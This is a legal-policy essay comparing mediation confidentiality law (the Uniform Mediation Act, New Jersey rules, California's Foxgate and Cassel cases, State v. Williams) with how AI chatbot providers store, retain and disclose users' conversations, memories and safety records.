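# When AI agents that remember conversations should keep or break confidence: lessons from mediation law

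## Secrecy, privilege and duties to disclose: the background

In mediation, a neutral mediator helps people in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement but cannot decide the dispute for them. Nearly every American state protects what people say in mediation, on the theory that they will speak openly only if nobody can use their words against them later. People now say similar things to AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. These services store the text of the conversation, and many also keep a persistent memory, which carries information about the user into later conversations. Little settled law addresses when an AI agent (a system that can also act for its user, for example by sending email) should keep such a confidence. Lawyers have argued over the same question about mediators for decades, and have written rules on it.

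Suppose a man is divorcing his wife, Anna. In a caucus, a private meeting between the mediator and one party, he says, "If Anna gets the house, I'll kill her." That evening he types the same sentence to an AI agent that can read his email and draws on his earlier conversations. Three legal questions arise about both the mediator and the agent. May they tell anyone, such as Anna or the police? Must they tell someone? Can a court compel them to produce the record of the conversation?

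The three questions can have different answers, so asking only whether a conversation is "confidential" doesn't settle them. The Uniform Mediation Act is a model statute that American states can adopt, and the Maine Legislature printed it with its drafters' notes in a 2003 bill. Under the Act, a mediator may not report on the mediation to the judge who will rule on the dispute, but the drafters made clear that mediators remain free to report threatened harm to the appropriate authorities. The mediator may therefore tell the police, but the Act doesn't require it. Any such duty comes from other state law, and the drafters note that some states "permit or require" a mediator to disclose a present and substantial threat of death or serious injury. The Act's privilege (a right to keep a communication out of legal proceedings) has an exception for threats of violence, so a judge could hear the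 sentence about Anna while the rest of the session stayed protected.

If the husband types the same sentence to the agent instead, whether to tell the police is now largely up to the provider, the company that runs the service. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) traced how chatbot conversations leave a user's control and found that providers work under an emergency-disclosure framework that lawmakers built decades ago for email and messaging. Providers choose their own criteria for referring a conversation to the police, mostly out of public view.

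Legislators have started to impose duties, but so far these mostly concern the user's own welfare. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that twelve American states have enacted companion-chatbot laws. All twelve require operators to prepare a response to users who talk of suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer them to a crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to talk of harming others or of imminent violence. If such a law covered the husband's agent at all, it would require the company to point him towards help, but not to warn Anna. Canada's Bill C-34 would put in place crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija,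 2026) still described the government's digital safety bill as a proposal at the end of September.

Mediation and chatbot conversations differ most in whether a court can compel their disclosure. Christakis writes that a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record and that no privilege covers the provider's copy. A court that wanted the husband's whole conversation would face the usual limits of relevance and scope, but nothing like the mediation privilege.

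Courts and litigants have three main tools for getting such records. A subpoena is a formal demand to testify or produce documents, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it. In American civil cases, a party's lawyer can usually issue one without asking a judge first. A judge must sign a warrant, after the police show probable cause to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. When the evidence is on a company's servers, the police typically serve the warrant on the company, which then searches its own systems. Discovery is the pretrial stage of a lawsuit, when each side can demand relevant documents and answers from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve records while they seek an order, and Christakis points out that such a request defeats both the delete button and the temporary-chat settings that users rely on.

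### Why mediators promise secrecy, and what it costs

Secrecy in mediation rests on a duty of confidentiality and a privilege. The duty is an obligation not to reveal what someone said, in court or out of it, while the privilege applies only in legal proceedings. A mediator can create the duty by promising secrecy, and the parties can sue if the mediator breaks that promise, but a promise cannot create a privilege. Promises, contracts and even court rules are "unavailing", in the drafters' word, against discovery and subpoenas, which is why legislatures had passed more than 250 mediation privilege statutes by the time the Maine Legislature took up the Act. The same limit applies to AI services, because a privacy policy is a promise and cannot block a subpoena.

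Mediation is kept secret mainly so that the parties will speak candidly. Freedman and Prigoff, two American lawyers writing in 1986, reasoned that because a mediator has no coercive power, the process depends on what the parties are willing to disclose. A mediator cannot order a husband to list his assets, as a judge can, and can only ask him what he would accept. He might be willing to give up the house if he could keep the dog, but he will not say so if his wife's lawyer can quote him at trial.

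The other reason is to protect the mediator's neutrality. A mediator who testifies will almost always help one side, and future disputants will know it. In *NLRB v. Macaluso*, a 1980 labour case, a federal appeals court held that the public interest in mediators' actual and perceived impartiality outweighed the benefit of one mediator's testimony. Some states also forbid mediators to pass what they hear to a judge or official who can affect the outcome. Without that rule, a mediator could pressure a stubborn party by hinting at a bad report.

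How much the law increases candour is less certain. The drafters supported the claim with law-review articles, not measurements of how frankly people talk. They also cited dissenters, including Scott Hughes, who argued in 1998 that nobody had made the case for a mediation privilege. They expected exceptions to do little damage, because people who know the limits can adjust by putting an agreement in writing or asking for corroboration of a doubtful claim. That seems right for a company with lawyers present, but less convincing for a frightened spouse or a chatbot user who has never read the terms.

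Secrecy can also keep relevant evidence out of court. The drafters describe a Texas case in which a defendant tried to get out of a mediated settlement by claiming duress. He had a heart condition and wanted to show that the mediator had refused to let him leave when he began having chest pains during the session. An absolute rule of secrecy would have prevented him from trying to prove this. The stakes are higher in criminal cases, where the excluded statement might convict a guilty person or clear an innocent one.

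Secrecy can also harm people outside the room, such as Anna, whom a listener could have protected. In several drafts, the drafters tried to write a general duty of silence for everyone in a mediation, but they gave up. The rule would have exposed ordinary people to lawsuits for talking to friends and relatives, and each draft drew calls for more exceptions, including reports of threats to the police and of abuse to public agencies. In the end, they left confidentiality outside legal proceedings to the parties' agreement and other state law. Anyone drafting a confidentiality rule for AI agents can expect similar calls for more exceptions.

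### What an AI service holds after one conversation

A mediator leaves a caucus with a memory of it and perhaps some notes, whereas an AI service may hold at least five kinds of record, which it deletes on different schedules.

The obvious record of a conversation is the transcript, its stored text. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons. A "temporary" chat never appears in the user's history unless the user saves it, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for Claude chats after an ordinary deletion.

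According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from the chat history. If the husband's agent ran on ChatGPT and had saved a note about his divorce, deleting either the chat or the note would leave the other in place. Even if he deleted both, OpenAI might keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the subject less likely to come up but doesn't erase any of the underlying material. He also can't check everything by reading the memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may omit details.

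An agent that acts for its user also leaves a record of the files it opened, the searches it ran and the messages it sent. Christakis argues that memory and agent features together turn a transcript into a long-running profile and a record of real-world actions, so a single legal demand reveals much more. Disconnecting an account from the agent does not help much. If the agent had found Anna's new address in the husband's email, the address would remain in the stored conversation after he disconnected the account. OpenAI tells users that they must delete the conversation to remove such information. Files that ChatGPT has saved to the user's library remain even after the conversation is deleted.

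AI companies also keep safety records. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so a record that the chat looked dangerous can remain five years after the text is deleted. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different kind of record. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations where there is a serious safety concern. If the husband asked a week later what time a certain office closes, such a note could change how ChatGPT interprets the question. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and separate from ordinary memory, and turning Memory off does not stop the company's limited safety uses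 of context.

The notes seem good but not perfect, averaging 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations. The lower factuality score matters little while a note only makes ChatGPT more careful, but it would matter a good deal if a police officer or a judge read the note without the conversation it was based on.

Deleted data can also remain in backups. In business workspaces, OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) found that Google kept encrypted backups of Gemini data for up to six months, and kept conversations for three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them.

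Different people can read each record. The user can open the transcript and much of the memory. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read a user's conversations unless the user agrees to share them with feedback or designated safety staff need them to enforce the usage policy. If users allow training on their chats, the company removes the link to their identity before any review and limits access to a small number of staff, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Employers may also have access, because OpenAI offers business customers a compliance interface to files in the workspace.

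Some services prevent the provider from reading conversations. In certain business deployments, the customer holds the encryption keys and OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of risky activity. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read the user's conversation with its AI. As Christakis observes, a company that cannot read a conversation cannot easily hand it over. It also cannot step in to prevent harm. The husband would therefore have stronger secrecy than any mediator could offer, and Anna would bear the risk of harm.

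### A professional and a company

The main difference between the two listeners is that a mediator is a person with professional duties, while a provider is a company holding records under terms it wrote itself. American mediators have had a general code since 1994. The revised version now in use is *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. For divorces like this one, the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC), a professional body, has a more detailed and more recent text, *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025). It uses "shall" where the mediator has no discretion and "should" where the mediator may depart from the standard only for a very strong reason.

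Under those standards, a mediator must explain the limits of confidentiality to the participants and should give examples, which may include threats of violence. The mediator must also discuss confidentiality before any separate session, so the husband would have had some warning before he spoke. A mediator who receives a subpoena should tell the parties immediately, and must not testify or hand over documents without a court order if doing so would, on a reasonable view, breach confidentiality. The standards have no legal force until a court or regulator adopts them, and AFCC does not make compliance a condition of membership. Still, they make it part of the mediator's job to resist disclosure on the husband's behalf.

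A provider has legal obligations too, and it can be liable for breaking its promises, but it can also rewrite those promises. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic began training on consumer chats unless users opted out, and lengthened retention from 30 days to five years for those who did not. They also recorded a ten-year retention period for conversations that users had submitted with feedback; Anthropic's current period is five years. The company can lengthen or shorten these periods, and few users will notice when it does.

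A provider can take on obligations closer to a professional's by contract, as OpenAI does for hospitals and other health customers that handle patient records. But the health-privacy agreement does not cover OpenAI's improved memory feature, so OpenAI tells these customers not to enter patients' health information when they use that feature.

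## The Uniform Mediation Act: a privilege with listed exceptions

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the American states, approved the Uniform Mediation Act in 2001, and the American Bar Association did so in 2002. According to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Uniform Mediation Act*, the two bodies spent five years on the text, hoping to reduce confusion in a field with more than 2,500 state statutes.

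Most states have still kept their own statutes. National Law Review's *Connecticut to Become Thirteenth State to Adopt Uniform Mediation Act* (2025) lists the District of Columbia and twelve states as earlier adopters: New Jersey, Vermont and Georgia in the East, Ohio, Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and South Dakota in the Midwest, and Idaho, Utah, Washington and Hawaii in the West. Maine is not on the list, although its 2003 bill reproduces the drafters' notes, and California has its own, much stricter rule. Legislatures can also change the act when they adopt it. Provencher compared the early state versions and found that most of the changes concerned the exceptions to the privilege.

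The newest version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Connecticut Uniform Mediation Act* (2025), closely follows the model. Since 1 October 2026 it has governed agreements to mediate regardless of when the parties made them, but it excludes mediations by the state's judges and court staff. New Jersey made only a few changes to the wording, but they are important.

The Act applies when a court or agency sends people to mediation, when the parties and the mediator agree to mediate in a record showing that they expect a privilege, or when the mediator offers mediation to the public. The notes in the Maine Legislature's bill give the example of a French department head who helps the heads of Spanish and Latin at the same university settle a quarrel. Without a written agreement, this is an informal favour, and nobody involved would expect a court to treat it as secret. Mediation between pupils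 at a school falls outside the Act even when it is formal, because the school may have to respond to a threat and later prove that someone made it. The Act also requires a mediator to be an "individual", which makes it hard to apply to an AI mediator.

### Who can block the evidence

Section 4 gives the parties the strongest form of the privilege. In a legal proceeding, each party can refuse to reveal anything said in the mediation and can stop anyone else from revealing it. If the husband offered to give up the house in exchange for the dog, he could prevent both Anna and the mediator from telling the trial judge about it.

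The mediator has a narrower right. Mediators can refuse to testify even when both parties want them to, but they can block other people's testimony only about what the mediators themselves said. An accountant the husband brought along would control only testimony about the accountant's own statements. The drafters gave the most power to the parties, whose candour matters most to a settlement, and borrowed much of the structure from the privilege between lawyer and client.

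The privilege covers what people communicate, but not the underlying facts. A tax return that the husband brings to the session is still open to discovery, but a note he writes on it to explain a figure is privileged. If Anna learns in the session that a neighbour saw something useful, her lawyer can subpoena the neighbour. A mediator could tell a court that a party wore a heavy overcoat on a hot day, since anybody could have seen that. But the mediator's opinion of whether the same party was fit to sign a contract would be privileged if it rested even partly on what the party said.

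That last rule would matter for AI services because they turn conversations into saved memories and safety summaries. A privilege that covered only the transcript would protect little if a litigant could demand the summary instead.

Section 5 makes the privilege hard to give up by accident. All parties must waive it expressly, either in a record or aloud during a proceeding, and the mediator must also agree before testifying. An earlier draft allowed people to waive the privilege through their conduct, as clients can waive attorney-client privilege. The drafters removed that option because people often discuss a mediation with friends and relatives, and shouldn't lose their rights by doing so.

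The change left a loophole. Anna could announce in court that her husband had admitted during the session to shredding bank statements, then use the privilege to stop him from responding. Section 5 prevents a person who makes such a disclosure from relying on the privilege, but only to the extent the other side needs in order to respond. It also takes the privilege away from anyone who uses the mediation to plan, commit or hide a crime. The drafters had in mind gang members who meet to arrange a drug deal and later call the meeting a mediation.

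People also can't use a privilege without knowing that a court is about to hear the evidence. This rarely matters when the same two parties go to trial, but the evidence may come up in a case between other people. The drafters suggest that parties include a notice clause in their agreement. Chatbot users are more exposed because a demand for their records can go straight to the provider.

### What section 6 lets into court

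Section 6 lists two kinds of exceptions. Some communications are never privileged, because the drafters thought society's need for the information always outweighs the interest in secrecy. For others, a judge must weigh that need against secrecy in each case.

A signed settlement is not privileged, since otherwise nobody could enforce it. An oral settlement stays privileged because the drafters feared that an exception for oral deals would leave little of the privilege, as nearly everything said in a mediation could bear on whether the parties had reached one. They admitted that this would hurt less sophisticated people, who may assume that a spoken agreement counts.

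The exception for violence covers threats and statements of a plan "to inflict bodily injury or commit a crime of violence". The wording does not require the threat to be credible. The drafters knew that people say such things in anger without meaning them, so they exempted only the threatening words from the privilege. This low threshold is tolerable because meeting it only makes a statement available as evidence. If it also triggered a call to the police, mediators would report many angry people who were never going to hurt anyone. So would an AI provider that treated every violent sentence as a reason for referral.

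The New Jersey Legislature's *Uniform Mediation Act* omits the words "of violence" from this exception, so it covers a threat or plan to commit "a crime". A stated plan to forge a deed or lie under oath therefore loses the privilege, just as a stated plan to hurt someone does.

The model act covers non-violent crime in a separate, narrower exception, which removes the privilege from a communication that someone intentionally used to plan, attempt or commit a crime, or to conceal an ongoing one. Merely talking about a crime does not remove the privilege. If two business partners used a caucus to work out how to bribe an inspector, those exchanges would lose protection, but their discussion of who owned the company's vans would not.

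The drafters deliberately left two things out of this exception. Admissions of past crimes remain privileged so that companies, for instance, can discuss an aggressive tax position they took years ago. Discussions of fraud that isn't also a crime remain privileged too, because civil cases often include fraud allegations of varying merit, and the parties may need to discuss them in mediation. Some states had chosen differently before the Act, including Nebraska and South Dakota, whose general mediation statutes had exceptions for crime or fraud.

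The drafters also considered an exception for past conduct that suggests future harm, such as a history of beatings. They rejected it, reasoning that the other party could still warn people and that the mediator could disclose where law or public policy required it. That leaves a gap in court, where statements about past violence stay privileged even though a pattern of violence can be better evidence of danger than a single angry threat.

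Other exceptions deal with misconduct in the mediation. A party can use what was said to bring a malpractice complaint against the mediator, and the mediator can use it in defence. The drafters considered this important because states don't generally license mediators, and lawsuits are one of the few checks on bad ones. New Jersey goes further and lifts the privilege for any claim against a mediator that arises from the mediation. A similar exception covers complaints against a party's lawyer or another participant, but nobody can compel the mediator to give evidence about them. Without that limit, each side would try to use the mediator as a tie-breaking witness.

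The exception for abuse and neglect applies when a child or adult protective agency is a party to the proceeding, but not in a private case such as a divorce. The drafters give the example of a husband who admits during divorce mediation that he sexually abused a child. The agency can use the admission in a case to protect the child, but the wife can't use it in the divorce. The drafters reasoned that the agency's case could stop the harm, while in the divorce the need for candour outweighed the need for the evidence. This reasoning is hard to accept when the divorce court will also decide who looks after the child.

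Agencies sometimes mediate abuse cases themselves, and an optional clause in the model act restores the privilege for those sessions. Connecticut requires both a court referral and the agency's participation, while New Jersey requires only the agency's participation.

#### The balancing test

In serious criminal cases, section 6 leaves the decision to a judge, who holds a private (in camera) hearing. The judge can allow the evidence only if the side that wants it shows that it is not otherwise available and that the need for it "substantially outweighs" the interest in confidentiality. The model act applies this test in felony cases and offers states optional wording to add misdemeanours, which Connecticut adopted. New Jersey applies the test to any crime under its criminal code.

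The drafters chose a balancing test because they saw that both disclosure and secrecy could do serious harm. Many criminal courts run programmes in which victims meet offenders, and some states support mediation between gangs. Neither works well if the participants can't discuss what they did. But keeping mediation evidence out of a criminal trial can send an innocent person to prison. Courts had already overridden mediation secrecy in such cases. In *Rinaker v. Superior Court* (1998), a California court put a juvenile's right to confront a witness above the mediator's statutory right not to testify. The Act applies the same test to prosecutors and defendants.

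A judge holds the same kind of private hearing when someone tries to get out of a contract made in the mediation. In the drafters' example, an injured person settles for a small sum because the driver falsely claimed in the mediation to have no insurance. The injured person could ask the judge to allow evidence of what the driver said, but could not force the mediator to testify about it. In a felony case, the judge can order the mediator to testify if the evidence passes the test.

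Under every exception, the court may admit only the part of a communication that the exception requires, and only for that purpose, but no equivalent rule covers chatbot records.

### What a mediator may tell a judge, the police or anyone else

The privilege lets people stay silent, but section 7 forbids a mediator to report on the mediation to a court, agency or other authority that may rule on the dispute. In a divorce case, the mediator can't tell the judge that the husband negotiated in bad faith or caused the talks to fail. The mediator may say whether the mediation took place, who attended and whether the parties settled, and may pass on a communication that section 6 leaves unprivileged. If a mediator breaks the rule, the judge may not consider the report.

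The model act also expressly allows the mediator to report evidence of abuse, neglect, abandonment or exploitation to the public agency responsible for protecting the victim. The Idaho Legislature's *Prohibited mediator reports* (2008), which the state amended in 2026, keeps this permission, but New Jersey left it out. The omission probably matters little, because the drafters regarded the permission as implied, since section 7 restricts only what a mediator tells the people who may decide the dispute.

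Under Section 8, the parties' agreement and other state law determine what may be disclosed to everyone else, including the police, the neighbours and the press. State laws that permit or require a warning about a serious danger override a promise of secrecy. The drafters suggest that, if there is time, the mediator may first ask a judge to decide in private whether the facts justify disclosure. A mediator who learns in the evening that someone plans to act that night is unlikely to have time for a hearing.

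None of these provisions creates a duty to warn. When a threat loses the privilege, the only change is that a court can get access to it. The Act gives Anna no right to hear about the threat, and any duty to tell her or the police has to come from another rule.

New Jersey has such a rule for its court mediation programmes. Rule 1:40-4, in State Rules' *Complementary Dispute Resolution Programs*, requires participants to keep mediation communications from outsiders unless they agree otherwise or the rule permits disclosure. A mediator *may* disclose a communication to prevent harm to others, to the extent that a court could admit it. A mediator *must* disclose information to a proper authority if the law requires it, or if the mediator reasonably believes that disclosure will prevent a participant from committing a crime or other illegal act likely to cause death or serious bodily harm.

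The permission to disclose therefore follows the exceptions to the privilege, but the duty to disclose has its own conditions. Because New Jersey's exception covers plans for any crime, a mediator there may reveal a planned forgery to protect its victim. The duty applies only if a participant is going to cause a danger to life or limb and the mediator reasonably believes that disclosure will prevent it. If the husband said that his brother, who was not in the mediation, was going to attack Anna, the duty would not clearly apply.

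When a New Jersey Courts committee proposed revising the rule to fit the Act, it kept the older duty to disclose threats of death or serious injury and added a duty to disclose whatever other law requires. Mediators could still miss that the rule also allows some disclosures it does not require. The confidentiality clause in the New Jersey Courts' *Standards of Conduct Mediators Court Connected Programs* bars them from disclosing anything unless the parties consent or a rule or law requires it, with no express exception for disclosures that are only allowed.

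### Four statements in a caucus

Suppose the husband makes four statements to the mediator in a caucus. The table shows how the model Act applies to each, and notes New Jersey's differences where they change the answer. A confidentiality agreement could further limit what the mediator may report.

| Statement | Privileged? | May the mediator report it? | Must the mediator report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
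| "If Anna gets the house, I'll burn it down with her in it." | No. | Yes, to the police or Anna, and even to the divorce judge. | Not under the Act. In New Jersey's court programmes, yes, if a report is likely to prevent it. |
| "I broke her brother's jaw last year." | Yes, unless a judge in a criminal case finds that it passes the balancing test. | The Act allows a report to the police, but not to the divorce judge. New Jersey's rule generally forbids both. | Only if another law requires people to report such crimes. |
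| "I've moved $80,000 to my cousin, and I'll leave it off my sworn statement." | Probably yes under the model. No in New Jersey. | The Act allows a report to the police. In New Jersey, the mediator may disclose it to prevent harm. | No, unless another law requires it. |
| "I beat our son with a belt until he bled." | Not in a protective agency's case. Yes in the divorce. | Yes, to the protective agency. | Often, under child-abuse reporting laws. |

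The threat to burn the house is the easiest case because it is a threat of both bodily injury and violent crime. A prosecutor could compel the mediator to repeat it, but not the husband's earlier remarks about the mortgage. If he had threatened to burn the house while it was empty, the answer would be less certain, because the model act doesn't define "crime of violence" and a court would have to decide whether burning an empty building is one. The question wouldn't arise in New Jersey, where arson is a crime whether or not anyone is home, but the state's duty to report might not apply if nobody was likely to be hurt.

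The Act protects the confession to the assault most firmly. If the brother sued for his injuries, the confession would be inadmissible, and no balancing test would apply. If the state prosecuted the husband, the prosecutor could ask for a private hearing, but the brother can testify about his jaw and a hospital presumably has the X-rays, so the prosecutor would struggle to show that the evidence was not otherwise available. New Jersey's permission to disclose doesn't help either, since it is for preventing harm and covers only what a court could admit.

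The hidden money shows how much depends on the wording of the exceptions. If the husband merely hoped that nobody would ask about it, he might be cheating Anna without committing a crime, and the model act deliberately leaves that kind of fraud privileged. His plan to lie in a sworn statement is a plan to commit a crime, but not a violent one. The model act's exception for non-violent crime applies only if he *used* the conversation to plan or conceal the crime. Telling the mediator about his plan arguably does neither, although asking the mediator to help with a false list of assets would be different. In New Jersey, stating the plan is enough to remove the privilege.

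Under the model, section 7 would probably stop the mediator from telling the divorce judge, the official best placed to do something about the money. Anna's lawyer can still demand the bank records, because they are not mediation communications. If Anna signs a settlement because she believed a false list her husband showed her, she can also ask a judge to admit what he said as evidence for undoing the settlement.

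The duty to report the beating comes from child-protection law. Utah's divorce-mediation statute, which the drafters cited, required the mediator to report abuse. New Jersey's child-protection law requires a report from anyone with reasonable cause to believe that someone has abused a child, and Rule 1:40-4 requires mediators to follow such laws. The mediator must therefore report the statement to the agency, which can use it in court, but the divorce judge can't hear it.

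An AI provider could copy this arrangement, in which confidentiality depends on who is asking and why, but not with a setting that marks a whole conversation as either private or reportable.

### State v. Williams: a defendant who needed the mediator

The New Jersey Supreme Court applied the criminal-case test in 2005, in a dispute between Carl Williams and his brother-in-law, Brahima Bocoum, who had been close friends. Bocoum heard that Williams had been gossiping about him, and he and two relatives left threatening messages on Williams's voicemail. The next morning Williams drove to Bocoum's house, and the two men fought.

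Bocoum said Williams took a machete from his car and cut him on the wrist. Williams denied having a machete during the fight. He said Bocoum had hit him in the shoulder with a large construction shovel and that he had acted in self-defence. The police found a machete sheath outside Bocoum's house and an unsheathed machete under a bed in Williams's apartment.

Williams also filed a harassment complaint about the voicemails. A municipal court sent it to mediation before a pastor, Josiah Hall, who couldn't settle it. More than a year later, Hall was in the audience at Williams's assault trial when a prosecution witness pointed him out. The defence lawyer spoke to him during a recess and asked to call him as a witness. With the jury out of the room, Hall told the judge that Bocoum had said in the mediation that he picked up a shovel, though not that he hit Williams with it. This contradicted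 the testimony of Bocoum, his wife and her brother Robert, who had all said he never picked one up.

The trial judge excluded Hall's testimony under a court rule that barred mediators from testifying in related cases. The jury convicted Williams of aggravated assault and a weapons offence, and acquitted him of another. He received three years' probation. On appeal, he argued that the exclusion had denied him his constitutional right to present a full defence.

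In *State v. Williams*, Justice Zazzali (2005), writing for a majority of five, applied the Uniform Mediation Act's test even though the Act was not yet in force in New Jersey at the time of the trial. Williams had to show that he wanted the evidence for a criminal proceeding, that his need for it outweighed the interest in confidentiality, and that it was not otherwise available. He argued that the Act was unconstitutional in requiring the need to "substantially" outweigh that interest. The court did not decide that question because it thought he would lose even without the word.

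The majority's main argument for secrecy rested on the mediator's neutrality. Williams had argued that Bocoum was not on trial and so had nothing to lose from Hall's testimony. Zazzali answered that a victim would hardly trust a mediator who could later help to clear the attacker. The opinion also cited a New Jersey pilot programme in which nearly 40 per cent of cases settled at mediation or within three months. That is evidence mediation can work, but it doesn't show how many of the settlements depended on secrecy.

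The majority thought Hall's evidence was weak. By his own account, everyone in the session had been talking at once, and the court described the scene as "bedlam". He lived near Williams's mother and had come to the trial after Williams told him about it. He did not support the claim that Bocoum had struck Williams. The defence had also got him to break confidentiality without first asking the court, and the majority did not want to reward that.

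The opinion also noted that nobody had transcribed or recorded the session. A session with an AI mediator would probably leave a record showing exactly who mentioned the shovel. Under the same test, that record would be easier to get into evidence than Hall's memory, so its existence would disadvantage anyone who was counting on secrecy.

Finally, the majority found that the jury had other evidence about the shovel. Williams had described it himself, and his wife had testified that her brother Robert admitted to lying about it on the stand. Williams had also told the jury that Bocoum admitted having the shovel during the mediation. Zazzali doubted that the Act would have allowed that testimony, since the privilege applies to parties as well as mediators, but neither side had raised the point.

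Justice Long, joined by Justice Albin, accepted the test but disagreed about how it applied. Every other witness to the fight or the alleged admissions was related to one of the two men by blood or marriage. Hall was the only one "without a proverbial 'ax to grind'", so his evidence was different in kind and the defence couldn't get it elsewhere. Long thought it could have changed the result of a very close case. In her view, the jury should weigh any doubts about Hall's memory or his ties to Williams, and the trial judge had expressly declined to exclude him for those reasons.

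The dissent seems stronger on whether the evidence was available elsewhere. A jury is much less likely to believe a defendant's own account of a helpful admission than the same account from a court-appointed pastor. The majority was right that Hall did not confirm the blow, but he would have contradicted all three prosecution witnesses on whether Bocoum picked up the shovel. The self-defence claim depended largely on whether the jury believed those witnesses.

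## California, England and the European Union: three other balances

The Uniform Mediation Act lists the exceptions to secrecy. California's legislature allowed far fewer, and the state's highest court has refused to add any. In England, judges made both the rule of secrecy and its exceptions. The European Union sets a minimum standard that member states can exceed.

### California's near-absolute rule

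The main provision in California is section 1119 of the *California Evidence Code*. In civil cases and other non-criminal proceedings, it bars evidence of "anything said" for the purpose of, in the course of, or pursuant to a mediation. The same bar covers writings, and a further clause makes everything the participants say to each other in the mediation confidential. The words "for the purpose of" extend the protection beyond the session, so if the husband emailed his lawyer a week earlier to plan his opening offer, that email would be inadmissible too.

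Most of the surrounding sections support this rule. A mediator may report to a court only if a court rule or other law requires it, and may say only whether the parties reached agreement. Anyone who subpoenas a mediator for protected evidence must pay the mediator's legal costs. A mediation ends automatically if the mediator and the parties do not communicate about the dispute for ten days, but secrecy continues after it ends. As under the Uniform Act, a bank statement that was open to discovery before the mediation remains so.

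The exceptions mostly concern consent and settlements. Disclosure is allowed if everyone who took part, including the mediator, expressly agrees. A court can see a signed settlement if its terms make it binding or open to disclosure, or if someone needs it to show fraud, duress or illegality. An oral settlement qualifies only if the parties record it, state on the recording that it is binding, and sign a written version within 72 hours.

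Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1117* excludes settlement conferences and certain family-court proceedings, including mediation over child custody and visits, from the scheme. Section 1119 would not apply if Anna and her husband went to the family court's custody mediation, but it would apply if they hired a private mediator to help them divide the house.

The statute has no exception for threats. As worded, if the husband threatened in private mediation to kill Anna, she could not use the threat in the divorce or in a civil application for a restraining order. The statute also does not expressly permit warning the police, although in the leading case even the side arguing for absolute secrecy accepted that mediators may report crimes.

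#### Three cases in which the court refused to make exceptions

That case was the California Supreme Court's *Foxgate Homeowners' Assn. v. Bramalea California, Inc.* (2001). The owners of a 65-unit condominium complex had sued its developer over construction defects, and the trial court had appointed a retired judge, Peter Smith, as mediator. The owners' lawyer brought nine experts to the first session, but the developer's lawyer came half an hour late with none. He told the other side, "This is your mediation, you can handle it any way you want." Smith cancelled the remaining sessions and reported the lawyer's "obstructive bad faith tactics" to the court, which ordered the developer and its lawyer to pay sanctions.

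An appeal court held that mediators could report such behaviour if they kept to a neutral account. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the statute was clear and that judges could depart from it only if its plain meaning led to absurd results. The owners could still prove that the lawyer had come without experts, since that was conduct rather than communication, but they could not quote him or use Smith's report.

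The California Supreme Court's decision in *Simmons v. Ghaderi* (2008) went further. A family had sued a doctor over a patient's death. At the mediation, the doctor authorised her insurer to settle for up to $125,000, and the family accepted an offer of that amount. She then withdrew her consent and left without signing. The family sued to enforce the oral deal, and for more than a year the doctor argued about its legal effect without disputing what had happened. She invoked mediation secrecy only just before trial.

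The trial judge enforced the deal, and an appeal court held that the doctor had raised secrecy too late. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that consent to disclosure had to be express, so a party could not give up secrecy through conduct in the lawsuit. The family lost its contract claim but could still sue for malpractice. The Uniform Act's rule against one-sided disclosures closes part of this gap.

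The harshest result came in the California Supreme Court's *Cassel v. Superior Court* (2011). Michael Cassel, who held a licence to use the Von Dutch clothing label, had agreed with his lawyers to accept no less than $2 million to settle a dispute over it. He said they kept him in mediation for 14 hours, called him greedy, threatened to abandon him just before trial and followed him to the bathroom to keep pressing him. At midnight he signed for $1.25 million. He later sued the lawyers for malpractice and fraud, and they asked the court to exclude from evidence their private conversations with him about the mediation.

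The court sided with the lawyers. It held that the conversations were "for the purpose of" the mediation, even though neither the mediator nor the other side heard them. The lawyers were also participants in their own right, so Cassel could not waive confidentiality on their behalf. The court saw some sense in this result, because if Cassel could quote his lawyers, they might need to reveal what the other side had said to explain their advice. But it left the legislature to decide whether the rule was wise. Justice Chin called the result "a high price to pay" and agreed only reluctantly.

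*Cassel* points to a risk in creating a strong privilege for AI conversations. If the provider counted as a participant with its own veto, a user who sued over dangerous advice might be unable to show the court what the chatbot had written, so a privilege meant to protect users could end up protecting the company from their claims.

#### What the written warning changed

*Cassel* divided lawyers and mediators. In *Mediation Confidentiality We Need Exceptions* (2013), a mediator who had welcomed *Foxgate* conceded that "we were wrong". A 2012 bill to overturn *Cassel* met strong opposition, so the legislature asked the California Law Revision Commission to study the question. The Commission's *Relationship Between Mediation Confidentiality and Attorney Malpractice and Other Misconduct* (2017) recommended an exception that would let clients prove misconduct by their lawyers and let lawyers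 rebut false accusations.

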